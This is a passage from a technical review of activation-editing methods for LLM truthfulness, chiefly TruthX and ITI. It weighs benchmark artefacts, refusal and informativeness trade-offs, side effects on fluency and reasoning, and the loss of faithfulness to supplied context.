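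An edit could exploit this pattern without making the model better informed. If it made the model more likely to say no, it would raise the probability of every answer that opens with a denial, and about four in five of those answers are true. Saying no more often would also help in written answers, because many of the questions prompt the model to repeat a myth.

Training on TruthfulQA can teach a classifier this habit. *Judging by the Cover* tests classifiers on misconception questions with the clues reversed, so that the false answer hedges or opens with a negation and the true one is a bare assertion. A classifier based on Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, scored 26.7% after training on the full benchmark, far worse than guessing. It scored 45.0% after training on a cleaned version with 476 of the 790 answer pairs. TruthX may be less exposed to this problem because it filters out shared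 words, but the filter cannot remove the traces of an earlier "no" or "cannot".

Liao and colleagues measured how much their own method, which also learns from true and false answers, benefits from training on the benchmark used for testing. Training on TruthfulQA raised MC1 on that benchmark by 24.2 points, while training on Natural Questions raised it by only 6.2 and training on TriviaQA raised it by 7.6. More than two thirds of the gain therefore depended on training with TruthfulQA. The reason could be TruthfulQA's style or its unusual subject matter, since neither of the other datasets concentrates on misconceptions.

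TruthX's transfer results are consistent with both explanations. The gain on Natural Questions suggests that it learned something besides denial, because denial is of little use in choosing between two short factual answers. However, GPT-4 wrote only the false answers, so the true and false answers may differ in style in some other way. The lack of improvement on TriviaQA does not prove that TruthX learned only style, because most errors there probably come from ignorance. The result is still a little surprising, because *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* found a higher share of recoverable errors on TriviaQA than on Natural Questions, though it tested a different model, which wrote its answers rather than choosing between two.

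### The controlled study of 2026

In *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Sun (2026) tried to remove the advantage of training on the test benchmark by training the learned methods on HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers, and testing them on TruthfulQA. Of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 100 answers, 56 were both true and informative with ITI, compared with 59 without it. (The paper's table gives the difference as 2 points, apparently by mistake.) Sun did not test TruthX.

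This is weak evidence against ITI, because a difference of three answers in 100 could easily be chance. Another method in the study was one point ahead of ordinary decoding on 100 questions but two points behind on all 817. Sun also had to write a new version of ITI for Llama 3, and tried strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, whereas Li and colleagues used 15 to 20. If the two versions measure strength in the same units, Sun's edits may have been too weak to have much effect.

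*Judging by the Cover* reports that style reveals which answers are correct even more readily in HaluEval than in TruthfulQA, mainly through their length, which is a problem for using HaluEval as training data. Sun's experiments also leave unclear how much training on the test benchmark inflates scores. Sun reports a gain of 7.5 points for an adapter, a small trained add-on, when 27% of TruthfulQA was in its training data, but a loss of 1.5 points in a separate experiment with the same overlap.

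Other results for ITI on newer models are mixed. Wang and colleagues found that ITI lowered True\*Info on four of six chat models, by up to 5.7 points, and raised it on the other two by up to 3.1. Liao and colleagues found a 7-point gain on the same Llama 3 model that Sun used.

The choice of judge may matter as much as the choice of method. Sun's adapter scored one point better than ordinary decoding when Llama-3.3-70B was the judge, but 21 points worse when Qwen-235B was. Li and colleagues had people check the GPT-3 judges on ITI's answers and found no sign of bias towards the edited model, which they attributed to ITI hardly changing the model's style. TruthX changes the style of answers considerably, and Zhang and colleagues report no such check.

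Sun also tried asking models to reason before answering. On 200 questions, this raised the share of true and informative answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 61% to 73%, without training or access to activations. It did not help Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already scored 76%.

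## Side effects on fluency, informativeness and the use of context

TruthX shifts the output of ten modules at every token, which could easily affect more than truthfulness. An edited model might write worse, decline more questions or make less use of the text in its prompt, and TruthfulQA scores would show little of these effects.

### Fluency and general ability

Zhang and colleagues tested fluency with perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens it is:

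$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the scoring model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. A perplexity of 4 means that the scoring model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens.

To test fluency, Zhang and colleagues generated answers to the TruthfulQA questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat unedited, edited in the truthful space and edited in the semantic space. They used the unedited model to compute the perplexity of every answer. The unedited model's answers had the lowest perplexity, and truthful-space edits raised it only slightly. Semantic-space edits produced many outliers with repeated or odd tokens. Zhang and colleagues conclude that TruthX can change truthfulness without harming the model's ability to write.

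The test rules out a gross breakdown in fluency but little else. Low perplexity means only that the scoring model assigns the text high probability, which can also be true of dull or repetitive text. A model that answered every question with "I have no comment" would probably score well. The paper has no human ratings of the answers, and the test omits ITI, which edits attention heads, so it cannot show that TruthX harms fluency less than that method does. However, the choice of scorer works against TruthX. The scorer is the unedited model, which picks the most probable token at each step when it answers, so almost any change to its answers will raise their perplexity.

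A later test covers mathematics and programming. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, ran TruthX and ITI on Qwen3-1.7B, a small Alibaba model, as competitors to their own editing method. The scores are percentages of problems solved:

| Benchmark | Unedited | ITI | TruthX |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.61 | 81.50 | 77.71 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 69.20 | 71.80 | 68.00 |
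| AMC23 (competition mathematics) | 40.00 | 37.50 | 35.00 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 65.24 | 65.24 | 64.63 |
| MBPP+ (programming) | 50.26 | 50.00 | 51.06 |

TruthX slightly lowers four of the five scores. The five-point loss on AMC23 is two problems out of 40, and the loss on HumanEval+ is one problem. Only the loss on GSM8K, about 25 questions out of 1,319, is large enough to take seriously. The original training code was not available, so the version tested is presumably a reimplementation. Still, all these tasks need long, exact outputs, so a badly damaged model would have done far worse.

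### Refusals and informativeness

ITI tends to make models decline to answer. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat replied "I have no comment" to 187 of the 817 questions with ITI, 144 with Truth Forest and 87 with TruthX. The share of informative answers was 86.29% without editing, 77.72% with ITI and 89.72% with TruthX.

These numbers also affect how to interpret the True\*Info scores, because a refusal counts as true. With TruthX, 10.3% of the answers were uninformative and 10.6% were refusals, so practically all the uninformative answers were refusals. If every uninformative answer counts as true, the share of answers that are both true and informative is the true share minus the uninformative share. That is 23% for the unedited model, 19% for ITI and 63% for TruthX. By this measure, TruthX's lead is larger than in True\*Info, while ITI made the model slightly worse,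 and its half-point gain in True\*Info came from refusing more often.

Llama-2-7B-Chat is a favourable case, however. The appendix to the TruthX paper lists the separate rates for all 13 models, and the informative share fell in seven of them. Two of the falls were under three points, but the other five were between 10 and 34. Some of the models, before and after the edit, in percent:

| Model | True | Informative | True\*Info |
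|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 36.96 → 72.95 | 86.29 → 89.72 | 31.90 → 65.45 |
| Llama-2-7B | 24.60 → 79.07 | 86.29 → 64.63 | 21.23 → 51.10 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.47 → 73.19 | 66.83 → 49.94 | 28.38 → 36.55 |
| Baichuan2-7B-Chat | 47.86 → 93.39 | 66.95 → 38.80 | 32.04 → 36.24 |
| ChatGLM3-6B-Base | 73.07 → 64.01 | 35.13 → 88.49 | 25.67 → 56.65 |

Four of the 13 models gained much less True\*Info than the rest because their answers became less informative after the edit. In all four, the share of true answers rose by more than 20 points, but the share of informative answers fell by more than 10.

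True\*Info partly hides this because a rise in one rate can offset a fall in the other. Baichuan2-7B-Chat's score rises by only four points, to 36%, but its behaviour changes much more. If we again count every uninformative answer as true, the edit raises the share of true and informative answers from 15% to 32% and cuts false answers from 52% to 7%, but it also raises uninformative answers from 33% to 61%. That trade-off may suit a medical reference tool better than a general assistant.

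Without this assumption, the published rates allow anything from 15% to 48% of the unedited answers to be both true and informative, so the edit could even have reduced the number of useful answers. Checking whether it did would require the individual answers.

ChatGLM3-6B-Base shows the opposite pattern. The share of its answers that were true fell by nine points, yet it had the third-largest gain in True\*Info because it began to answer questions it had left unanswered.

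Wang and colleagues also tested TruthX on Llama-2-7B-Chat for their TruthFlow paper, using GPT-4 as the judge. In their test, the number of informative answers fell from 369 to 360 out of 409, instead of rising slightly as before. They also point out that the best reference answer to some TruthfulQA questions is "I have no comment", so giving fewer informative answers is not always a fault.

### Longer and more cautious answers

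TruthX makes Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers more cautious, which can improve them. When asked about the benefits of eating an apple a day, the unedited model overstated the evidence by answering that the habit reduces the risk of heart disease and some cancers. The edited model mentioned the same benefits but added that the evidence is not conclusive and that more research is needed.

Caution can also make an answer less useful. When asked how long to wait before filing a missing person report, the unedited model correctly said to file one as soon as you realise someone is missing. The edited model replied that there is no specific period and that the decision depends on the circumstances and the person's age. The edited reply isn't exactly false, but the first would help a worried relative more.

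In other cases the edit adds detail but doesn't make the answer more accurate. Veins look blue because of how skin and blood absorb and scatter light, although the blood in them is dark red. The unedited model's answer was that the colour comes from light interacting with oxygen-rich blood, which is half right. With TruthX, the answer was that veins contain oxygenated blood and that this blood is blue. Both claims are false, and the answer no longer includes the correct point about light.

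Because the judges favour long answers, some of the rise in informativeness from 86.29% to 89.72% may simply reflect length.

At an editing strength of −1, True\*Info falls from 31.90% to 7.71%, but the answers remain grammatical and on topic. One reads, "Veins appear blue because they are secretly powered by unicorns." Fluency therefore doesn't show whether an edit has made a model more truthful. The published examples are mostly too absurd to deceive anyone, so they are weak evidence that negative editing could produce convincing misinformation.

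### Answering from supplied text

Developers often put documents into a model's prompt for it to use in its answers, such as search results newer than its training data. Context-faithfulness is how closely a model follows such text when it conflicts with what the model learned in training. In *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?*, Bi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how TruthX, ITI and other methods affect context-faithfulness. Several of these researchers work at the same institute as the TruthX team.

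The test used MQuAKE, a collection of questions that require several linked facts, and placed altered versions of some of those facts in the prompt. One question asks for the official language of the country where the spouse of the creator of WWE Velocity, a wrestling programme, is a citizen. The prompt states that Stan Lee created the programme and that the official language of the United States is German. To reach the expected answer, German, the model has to know that Stan Lee's wife was Joan Lee and that she was a US citizen. A model that ignores the prompt would start from the real creator, Vince McMahon, whose wife Linda McMahon is a US citizen, and answer English.

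Before each question, the prompt also shows worked examples in which the answer follows the altered facts. In the last column below, the model writes out its reasoning before answering, which researchers call chain of thought. The figures are raw accuracies for Llama-2-7B-Chat, because the paper's stated declines mix relative and absolute changes:

| Method | 3 examples (%) | 10 examples (%) | 10 examples, chain of thought (%) |
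|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 68.5 | 81.3 | 82.5 |
| ITI | 51.9 | 67.5 | 65.7 |
| TruthX | 26.7 | 32.7 | 26.5 |

TruthX lowers the model's accuracy by more than half in every column, and ITI lowers it by 14 to 17 points. More examples help the unedited model twice as much as the edited one. Writing out the reasoning helps the unedited model slightly but lowers TruthX's score by six points. Bi and colleagues suggest that the extra steps give an edited model more chances to recall what it learned in training and so override the prompt.

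The gain in accuracy on long answers was small by comparison. Bi and colleagues measured accuracy with FActScore, which splits an answer into individual facts and checks each one. TruthX raised the score from 63.8% to 65.3%, while ITI lowered it to 62.4%.

To explain the decline, Bi and colleagues compared the probabilities of tokens that distinguish the supplied fact from the remembered one, such as "German" and "English". On average, tokens from the supplied facts were 33.6 points more probable in the unedited model, while the remembered ones were 7.6 points more probable with TruthX. They also compared the model's activations at these tokens before and after adding the altered facts. In the unedited model, the new text spread the activations over a much wider area of a two-dimensional plot. With TruthX they stayed close to where they had been, which Bi and colleagues take as a sign that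 the edit ties the model to what it learned in training. The plots are weaker evidence than the probabilities because they were made with t-SNE, which does not reliably preserve distances or spread.

### Truthfulness, stubbornness or damage

A method that makes a model more truthful should perhaps make it resist false claims in the prompt, such as that Stan Lee created WWE Velocity or that German is the official language of the United States. Some of the outputs that Bi and colleagues count as failures therefore look reasonable. In one, the model followed the altered facts as far as the United States and then objected that the country's language is primarily English. In another, it answered German "based on the provided context" and added that this was incorrect. Many users would prefer that answer to a bare "German". The accuracies do not distinguish such replies from those that silently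 ignore the prompt.

But the worked examples show that the task is to reason from the stated facts, which a model can do without asserting that they are true. The larger worry is text that is both new and true. If a document reports that a country has elected a new president, the claim conflicts with the model's training just as the claim about Stan Lee does. TruthX adds no knowledge, so it can't make a model reject the false claim and still accept the true one. Developers who rely on retrieved documents should therefore expect the edit to do some harm.

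The edit may also have damaged the model's ability to read a prompt or link several facts, which would lower accuracy even without any conflict. Bi and colleagues partly address this with MeLLo, a procedure that breaks each question into simpler ones and checks each answer against the supplied facts. Accuracy still fell from 54.5% to 22.6%. However, MeLLo requires the model to follow a complicated format, so a damaged model would do badly with it too.

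*Two Birds with One Stone* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides more evidence of damage. It tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on questions about the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of texts with labels for how one statement relates to another. TruthX lowered the overall score from 17.4 to 5.8, and ITI lowered it to 14.8. The overall score is the product of three parts, and nearly all of the fall under TruthX came from the score on counterfactual questions, which test robustness. That score dropped from 27.1 to 9.6. These questions are about relations within a text, so a stronger pull towards remembered facts does not obviously explain the drop.

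The Qwen3 results are evidence against severe general damage, though they concern another model. The shift in token probabilities is also evidence against it, because damage alone would probably weaken both the supplied and the remembered answer, whereas TruthX strengthened the remembered one. General damage and resistance to falsehood probably both contribute. A simple control would separate them by asking the same kind of linked questions with true facts in the prompt. If the edited model still fails, the problem is not resistance to falsehood.

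### Attempts to secure both aims

The paper that introduced the discourse test also proposes a remedy, called SPACE. SPACE trains probes on TruthfulQA and on the discourse questions and keeps the attention heads that rank highly for both. It clusters their activations and computes a direction towards the region where the truthful and faithful clusters overlap. While the model runs, SPACE adds this direction to the selected heads, much as ITI does. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it raised the discourse score from 17.4 to 26.1 and True\*Info from 57.6% to 67.1%, while TruthX reached 63.6% on True\*Info.

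Wang and colleagues also offer a proof that the truthful and faithful regions must overlap, but it assumes its conclusion. It takes as a premise that any weighted mixture of a truthful point and a faithful point lies in both regions. A mixture can give all its weight to either point, so the premise puts every truthful point and every faithful point in both regions, which makes the regions identical. The experiments are better support, although SPACE trained on a fifth of the data from both benchmarks, while TruthX's training does not include discourse questions. The experiments also do not show whether SPACE helps when a prompt contradicts what the model learned.

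In a companion paper, *Truth-Aware Context Selection*, the TruthX team filters the prompt instead of editing the model's activations. Yu, Zhang and Feng (2024) first measured how strongly information in the prompt affects Llama-2-7B-Chat's answers. When the model chose between a true and a false answer to TruthfulQA questions, it was right 56.7% of the time with no added information, 88.8% with true information in the prompt and 10.3% with false information. The unedited model's tendency to follow the prompt, which makes it good at MQuAKE, evidently also makes it easy to mislead.

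Their method trains a classifier on each layer's activations to predict whether a piece of text is true. It averages the outputs of the five best classifiers for each token or sentence, and blocks the model's attention to text whose average is below a threshold. When half of the prompts contained true information and half false, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 49.1% to 62.5%. On ConflictQA, another set of questions with supporting or contradicting evidence, accuracy rose only from 79.9% to 81.3% when four fifths of the information was true.

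This kind of filter is most useful against errors that the model could already have recognised. Yu and colleagues built the classifiers to work without external knowledge, so the classifiers may label a true report of an event after training as false, and the method would then hide that report from the model.
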